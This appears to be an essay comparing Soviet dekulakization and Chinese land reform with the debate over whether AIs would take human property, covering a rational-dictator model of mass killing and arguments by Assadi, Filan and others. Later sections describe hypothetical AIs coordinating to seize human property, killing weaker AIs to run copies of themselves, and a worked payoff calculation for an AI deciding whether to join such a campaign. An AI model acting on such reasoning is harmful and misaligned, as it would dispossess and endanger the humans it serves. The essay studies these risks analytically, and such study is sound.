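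The historian Norman Naimark considers the legal definition of genocide too narrow. According to Stanford News (2010), he blames Soviet diplomats, who kept social and political groups out of the United Nations convention. Naimark has a good case that the definition protected Stalin. But a broader definition would change the legal name of the crime without explaining why the government committed it.

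Mann also argues that leaders seldom plan mass killing from the start. They usually try compromise or ordinary repression, then something harsher, and turn to killing as a "Plan C" when those fail. The Soviet government moved from taxes to fines and auctions, and then to deportation. China's path was less steady. Rent reduction was working when the party dropped it in 1946, and the largest recorded wave of executions came after the party had won the war and no longer had the military concerns that had held it back in 1948.

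### Poor information and the killing of innocents

Many of the victims had neither been rich nor opposed the government, which is a problem for every explanation based on the threat from owners. Gregory and colleagues offer a model in which a calculating dictator would still remove such people. They assume that a revolt succeeds if enemies of the regime exceed a certain share of the population. The dictator therefore has to reduce the number of enemies below that limit, but his police cannot always identify them.

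The model has three main quantities:

- α, the share of enemies in the population;
- θ, the share at which a revolt succeeds;
- ρ, the probability that the police classify a given person correctly.

The share of real enemies among the people labelled as enemies is:

p = ρα ÷ (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

To bring the share of enemies down to θ, the dictator must remove a share of the population equal to:

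m = (α − θ) ÷ (p − θ)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of people are enemies and a revolt succeeds if enemies exceed 3 per cent. In this example, bad information quickly increases the number of victims.

| Police accuracy (ρ) | Real enemies among those labelled (p) | Population removed (m) | Innocent people removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.1% | 0 |
| 95% | 50% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
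| 80% | 17% | 13.9% | 11.5% |

At 80 per cent accuracy the dictator removes nearly three times as many people as there are enemies, and five in six of those removed are innocent. This happens because innocent people so outnumber enemies that even a small error rate catches more innocents than enemies. This is the central result of the published version of the study, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011). Stalin seems to have accepted the logic. In 1937 he told people to report anything suspicious, even if they were right only 5 per cent of the time.

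The model offers an explanation for why the Great Terror killed so many more people than dekulakization. Stalin was more secure in 1937, which by itself should have reduced the killing. But he believed he had more enemies, and they were harder to identify than peasants with land and livestock.

Police records from 1930 do not support the idea that kulaks were easy to identify. Even by the OGPU's own count, fewer than half of the people it arrested in that year's campaign were kulaks. The study's reasoning is also circular, because it estimates how many enemies Stalin thought he had partly from the size of his quotas and then uses that estimate to explain the quotas. The study acknowledges that it has not proved Stalin reasoned this way, only that his campaigns are consistent with the model.

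A second version of the model, in which the police arrest people at random and convict those they judge to be enemies, has a clearer problem. If enemies are a minority and the police are right more than half the time, as the researchers assume, the police cannot convict more than half of the people they arrest. The conviction rate of about a third in 1930 is within that limit, but the police convicted 85 per cent in 1937. The obvious explanation is that they were not arresting people at random, since they had card files, names from earlier interrogations and a quota to fill.

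The model also does not account for enemies created by the repression itself. Rural revolts multiplied in 1930, so a policy meant to reduce the number of enemies was creating new ones for at least some months. The paper acknowledges this gap.

Their description of how officials behaved may be more useful than the equations. Soviet factory managers asked for low production targets because they had to find the labour and materials to meet them, whereas police chiefs in 1937 asked for high arrest targets. As in 1930, an extra arrest was safer for an officer than a missed one, and he could now be arrested himself for releasing a supposed enemy. Interrogators also had to get the names of accomplices. In one Novosibirsk case, one confession implicated five conspirators. If each of them had named five more people, and each of those another five, the next two rounds would have produced 25 and then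 125 suspects.

These incentives help explain the excess arrests of 1930, the invented crimes in Sichuan and the Chinese counties that asked for higher quotas. They cannot explain why the quotas existed, because officials were competing to please leaders who had already decided to remove a class of people. Those leaders could also slow the officials down when they chose to.

### Did liquidation pay the Soviet state?

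The state got more grain, but most of the extra grain came through the collective farms, which Bauman's plan would also have created. Exiling the kulaks could benefit the state further only through the value of their forced labour, less resistance in the villages, and pressure on other peasants to join the farms.

Resettlement was expensive from the start. Siberian officials requested between about 550 and 800 rubles per family, which would have used up most of the 1,000 rubles' worth of property that an average kulak household had owned. Moscow avoided much of this cost by refusing to pay.

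Gregory and colleagues attribute the shortfall in deportations in 1930 mainly to the cost of transport and of preparing the settlements. By their count, the government aimed over the longer term to dekulakize between 726,000 and 1.2 million households, including those resettled within their own regions, and had dekulakized between 500,000 and 794,000 by the end of 1932.

The deportees' later work in forests and mines had some value to the state, since few free workers would go there. But the country lost the many deportees who died, and the state had to build tractors to replace the horses lost during the campaign.

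Economic historians have questioned whether collectivization as a whole helped pay for industry. The Soviet economist A. A. Barsov calculated that agriculture's net contribution to the rest of the economy did not increase during the First Five-Year Plan of 1928–1932. The government took more from the villages through deliveries, but it also had to send them machinery, and peasants earned high prices for the food they could still sell privately. Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), simulated Soviet growth with and without collectivization and found that the country could have industrialized almost as fast if peasants had kept their farms and the state had still invested heavily in industry. In his account, collectivization helped mostly by driving people from the villages into factory jobs.

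Simulations of this kind depend on how peasants would have responded to prices in a Soviet Union that did not collectivize, which nobody can observe. A defender of Stalin could also argue that the government had to control the harvest because it needed guaranteed grain deliveries in particular years, and a good average over a decade would not have fed the towns in 1930. But the collective farms gave the government that control whether or not the former owners had been deported to Siberia.

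The political benefit is harder to measure. The revolts of early 1930 failed, and organized peasant resistance never again threatened the government as it had that spring. Exile probably helped by removing potential leaders, but so did troops, Stalin's temporary retreat in March and, later, the famine. The leadership still saw former kulaks as a threat in 1937, when it had a large police force and almost all peasants were in collective farms, and it listed them first among the targets of Order 00447.

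## The campaigns and the debate over AI and human property

If AI systems come to do nearly all the work, people will have to live on what they own or on what a government pays them. They would be rentiers in an economy run by others, much like Chinese landlords who did no farm work. Writers on AI disagree about whether AIs strong enough to take human property would do so.

Writers on AI and human property hardly ever mention dekulakization or Chinese land reform. Their examples include War Communism, the Spanish conquest of Mexico, the removal of the Cherokee and the decline of Europe's aristocracy. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks the closest precedent for his worst case is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. *The Great Terror on steroids* (2025) considers AI-driven purges under Stalin, but in that scenario a human ruler uses the AI. Treating the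 two campaigns as precedents for AIs taking property is therefore an inference, and some of these writers might reject it.

### Assadi's argument and Filan's objection

In *The case for AI property rights*, a blog post last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AIs should be able to earn wages and own assets. He expects AIs that own property to respect human property too, even if humans have nothing else to offer. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

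Assadi argues that property rights protect each owner only while everyone expects them to last. If some AIs took everything humans owned, every other AI would have to worry that it could be next. Many would work and invest less, so the winners would find less to buy. Assadi compares this to the position of Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He cites the economic collapse under War Communism as evidence of the damage such seizures do.

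Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, since it would have no partners to frighten. He puts the chance of the runaway software improvement that could produce such an AI at 5 to 10 per cent. The argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate perfectly, but he expects them to keep hiding information from one another and struggling to make binding promises.

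The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein had already proposed similar rights. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by disabling the other first, and that trade would give both sides something to lose. Assadi points out that they assume AIs will want to buy human labour, whereas his own argument is meant to work even if AIs do not.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares future humans to American retirees. Someone with a six-figure salary gives up roughly 20 per cent of it to support old people, because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. AIs might tolerate taxes for the same reason, unless the rate were around 99 per cent. Humans would also start with leverage, since they own the computers, factories and power supplies that the first advanced AIs would need.

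In the February 2026 interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that Alaskans work and are otherwise much like other Americans. If humans produced nothing, AIs could limit seizures of property to those who did no useful work, and an AI with a job would have little reason to feel threatened.

Assadi replied that no AI's job is likely to last forever. Newer models will replace each AI, which will then be living on its savings as humans were. It would not want to have helped establish that "the useless ones can be liquidated". He noted the similarity to War Communism. The Bolsheviks' 1918 constitution included the rule that whoever does not work shall not eat.

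Assadi added that even an AI that expected never to become obsolete might hold back, because weaker AIs could refuse to work for the same wages. Filan objected that the strongest AI might gain by killing the weaker ones and running copies of itself on their computers, whereas no American could fill Alaska with copies of himself. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first.

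### Losing a share or losing everything

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, assumed that human property would survive full automation and asked which humans would end up with it. They concluded that without a steep worldwide tax on capital, nearly everything would go to the people who started out richest and saved the most.

Critics attacked the assumption in early 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Dos Capital* that AIs allowed to own capital would eventually own all of it. If humans lost their wealth too slowly, he expected AIs to cooperate in taking it while still respecting one another's property. He wrote that this had often happened to groups with wealth but little power, though he gave no examples. Chinese landlords under Communist rule are a reasonable example. Soviet kulaks fit less well because they had so little wealth.

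Simon Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, argued that property depends on someone's power to enforce it, and that AIs could recognize each other's claims without recognizing human claims. One commenter replied that if AIs follow their developers' instructions, the existing order could continue, because the companies and officials in charge would want to keep it.

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humans could lose their dominance even if no one seizes their property. European aristocrats owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began, but most of the new wealth went to newcomers. If the original owners capture 99 per cent of the value in each round of growth, their share still halves after 69 rounds. If they capture only half, it falls below 1 per cent after seven rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents have probably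 captured less than half.

In this scenario, humans could become much richer even as their share shrank. Millidge notes that aristocrats lost their position violently in many countries and peacefully in many others.

The kulaks' share of output in the grain regions had already fallen by almost half when Stalin decided to eliminate them. The Soviet case therefore offers little reassurance that owning only a small share of property might make humans safer, on the grounds that AIs would gain little by taking it.

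### Who bore the cost

War Communism shows that expropriation can ruin an economy, but not that rulers who know this will avoid it. Assadi writes that Lenin soon retreated and that the Soviet Union then accepted limited property rights. He leaves out that from 1929 Stalin and his colleagues forced peasants off their private farms, even though they had seen both the collapse and the recovery.

The second attempt was also a disaster for the peasants. But the state collected more grain than before, and the leaders who ordered it did not go hungry. Assadi's argument is based on the damage to the whole economy, whereas a ruler may care only about the part that affects him. AIs that depended on a complex economy might suffer more of the damage than Stalin did, which would make them more cautious.

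Thompson (2025) uses an economic model to argue that even a single dominant AI would stop short of taking everything. The AI would have an "encompassing interest" in what humans produce, because ruining them would reduce its income. If there were several such AIs, people could flee from one that took too much to a rival.

Stalin's government had a similar interest in what peasants produced, and it left most of them alive and working. But it still took enough grain to help cause a famine that killed millions, and the peasants had no rival ruler to flee to. A ruler's interest in output would give even less protection to humans who produced nothing.

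Chinese landlords were closer than kulaks to the idle owners Filan had in mind, since their tenants could farm without them. Assadi's warning about economic collapse is therefore weakest for Chinese land reform, the case that most resembles a world where humans live off what they own.

### Did people fear they could be next?

The Chinese Communist Party drew a line much like the one Filan described. Its labour test and the 1950 law let rich peasants who worked keep land, while idle landlords lost theirs.

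Assadi would be right to say that this protection did not last. Within a decade the state had taken back all the land, including the fields it had given to the poor. Soviet peasants who had helped search their neighbours' barns also lost their farms to the collectives. Between 1937 and 1940 the Soviet state executed Yagoda, Messing and Yezhov, who had been among those in charge. Liu Shaoqi, who had drafted the Chinese directive of May 1946, died in detention in 1969.

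Few of them could have foreseen this, whereas Assadi expects AIs to know from the start that newer AIs will replace them. That difference is the best defence of his argument. But many people in both campaigns were already afraid, and fear often made them take part. A peasant who spoke up for a kulak could be added to the dekulakization list. Chinese officials from richer families took extreme positions in 1947 to avoid suspicion.

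A calculation with invented numbers shows why fear can work this way. Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and must decide whether to join a campaign against human owners. If the campaign succeeds, joining brings it another 10, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it will be the next target and lose everything. If enough AIs refuse, the campaign fails and those who joined pay a penalty of 20.

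Joining is then worth 0.7 × 110 = 77 if the campaign succeeds and 80 if it fails. Suppose also that the winners take everything from any AI that refused. Refusing is worth nothing if the campaign succeeds and 100 if it fails. With q as the chance of failure, the AI should refuse only if:

100q > 80q + 77(1 − q)

It must therefore be at least 79 per cent sure that the campaign will fail. The table shows how this threshold changes with the later risk, and what happens if the winners leave refusers alone at first but expose them to the same later risk.

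| Risk of being next later | Confidence needed if refusers lose everything | Confidence needed if refusers are safe at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 33% |
| 30% | 79% | 26% |
| 60% | 69% | 17% |

Doubling the later risk from 30 to 60 per cent lowers the required confidence by only ten percentage points, while removing the immediate punishment lowers it by more than fifty. Fear of being next therefore gives people good reason to stop a campaign before it can punish them, but little reason to resist it alone once it can.

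The Chinese correction of 1948 is better evidence for Assadi's argument. Middle peasants were afraid to prosper, and the party restrained the attacks partly because it needed their grain and had their relatives in its army. Frightened Soviet peasants also caused the state losses by killing or selling their animals, much as Assadi imagines weaker AIs destroying their computers. The government lost about half the country's horses but continued collectivization because it could take grain from the collective farms by force.

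Assadi's imagined strike would therefore protect humans only if the strongest AIs needed the willing work of weaker ones. If the strongest AIs could replace the weaker ones with copies of themselves, as Filan suggested, the threat of a strike would be much less of a deterrent.

Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one seizure makes the next more likely. As an illustration, he supposed that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one. If 100 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Assadi answered that other AIs might step in to protect the system. In the Soviet Union, several regions began expelling kulaks in 1929 without a national order, and within months Moscow had made expulsion national policy.

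### Organization and ideology

Assadi doubts that AIs would attack humans just because the two groups are easy to tell apart. He says most such divisions do not lead to war. The history of Chinese land reform supports him. China's poor had long outnumbered their landlords, and in Long Bow, organizers had to persuade villagers to accuse even a hated official.

Turchin argues in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* that popular anger leads to revolution only when "counter-elites", members of the elite who break away, organize it against the government. In Russia and China, an armed party organized that anger. A large number of AIs would not be dangerous just because of its size, but a small group that could direct the others might be.

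That group could also be human. Carvalho describes an unlikely but catastrophic future in which the rich and powerful no longer need anyone else's labour and stop supporting democracy, schools or welfare payments. Giving AIs property rights might do little to stop the people who control the AIs from taking other people's property.

Assadi attributes most wars of extermination to irrational ideology, or to threats that a group carries out to keep its credibility. He does not think irrational ideology fits the usual worry about AI, which concerns systems that pursue their goals rationally. Ideology mattered in both campaigns because it determined who counted as an exploiter. But the Soviet leaders also wanted control of the grain, and the Chinese party wanted recruits and obedient villages. Under some assumptions about danger and haste, seizing property could even yield more than taxing it.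 Irrationality therefore explains only part of the campaigns.

Neither campaign was a war of extermination, which makes them more relevant to AI. Most of the deportees who died in Soviet exile died after the state had taken their food and tools and failed to provide for them. Assadi finds it silly to worry that AIs would kill people for the matter in their bodies, since people own far more matter than their bodies contain. Filan replies that people need some of that other matter to live. An AI that wanted only people's land and power plants could kill a great many people by taking that property, even if it intended no deaths.

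### Where the comparison breaks down

Kulaks were working farmers who could still cut timber or mine coal in exile, which gave the Soviet state some reason to keep them alive. Chinese landlords who lost their rents could farm the land they were given. If AI made human labour worthless, people could not fall back on work in either way, so losing their property might be more dangerous for them.

Humans would also be easier to single out than kulaks were. Nobody knew exactly who counted as a kulak, so many middle peasants were afraid and sold their animals. An AI would know that it was not human, which weakens Assadi's argument, because those outside a clearly defined group have less reason to fear being next.

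Trammell and Patel suggest that a state might use taxation to equalize income from capital without threatening other rights, because people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. AIs might likewise treat human ownership as a special case. Assadi's best answer is still that AIs can become obsolete too, and an AI that had stopped working would also be living on capital.

Other differences favour humans. The Soviet government was short of grain, and the Chinese party was fighting a civil war when it resumed seizing land, but a very rich AI economy could support every human with a tiny fraction of its output. AIs might also have no grievance to avenge, whereas Chinese organizers could remind villagers of years of rents, debts and beatings. Many of the killers also hoped to get a field or an ox.

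AIs could acquire a grievance if humans owned them and forced them to work. Assadi gives the example of Haiti, where the new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French in 1804, after former slaves had won their freedom. Chinese landlords did not own their tenants, so slave revolts may be a better comparison than land reform for AIs without rights. Assadi also accepts that AIs might develop nationalist ideologies.

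AIs that coordinate better than people might be better at protecting a system of property, or at organizing a seizure of human property. Stalin and Mao had to work through officials who misunderstood orders, exaggerated and stole, and some villagers refused to cooperate. A group of nearly identical AIs would have fewer such problems. It would also have less need to win over bystanders by beating owners in public.

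Unlike the kulaks and the Chinese landlords, property owners in democracies today have courts and legislatures that could slow a seizure. Governments in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea broke up large estates without trying to eliminate the owners as a class. Assadi hopes that AIs will develop within institutions like courts and legislatures and come to depend on them. This seems more plausible if AIs gain power over decades rather than in a year.

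### Why two cases give no odds

Dekulakization and Chinese land reform are well known because they were so deadly. Estimating how often owners suffer such violence requires counting every case in which a stronger group did not need them, including those in which they sold their property, lost influence slowly or received compensation. Two violent cases would be 40 per cent of a total of five, but 4 per cent of a total of fifty.

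Even a complete count of cases would be hard to use as evidence about AI. The worst cases were not independent of one another, because the Chinese party had learned its Marxism from the Soviet Union and North Vietnam copied China's execution ratio. All of them also involved humans taking property from other humans.

Dekulakization and Chinese land reform disprove the claims that leaders who know the harm expropriation does will never go ahead with it, and that people who could be next will never help them. But the two cases do not establish whether Assadi is right to put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.
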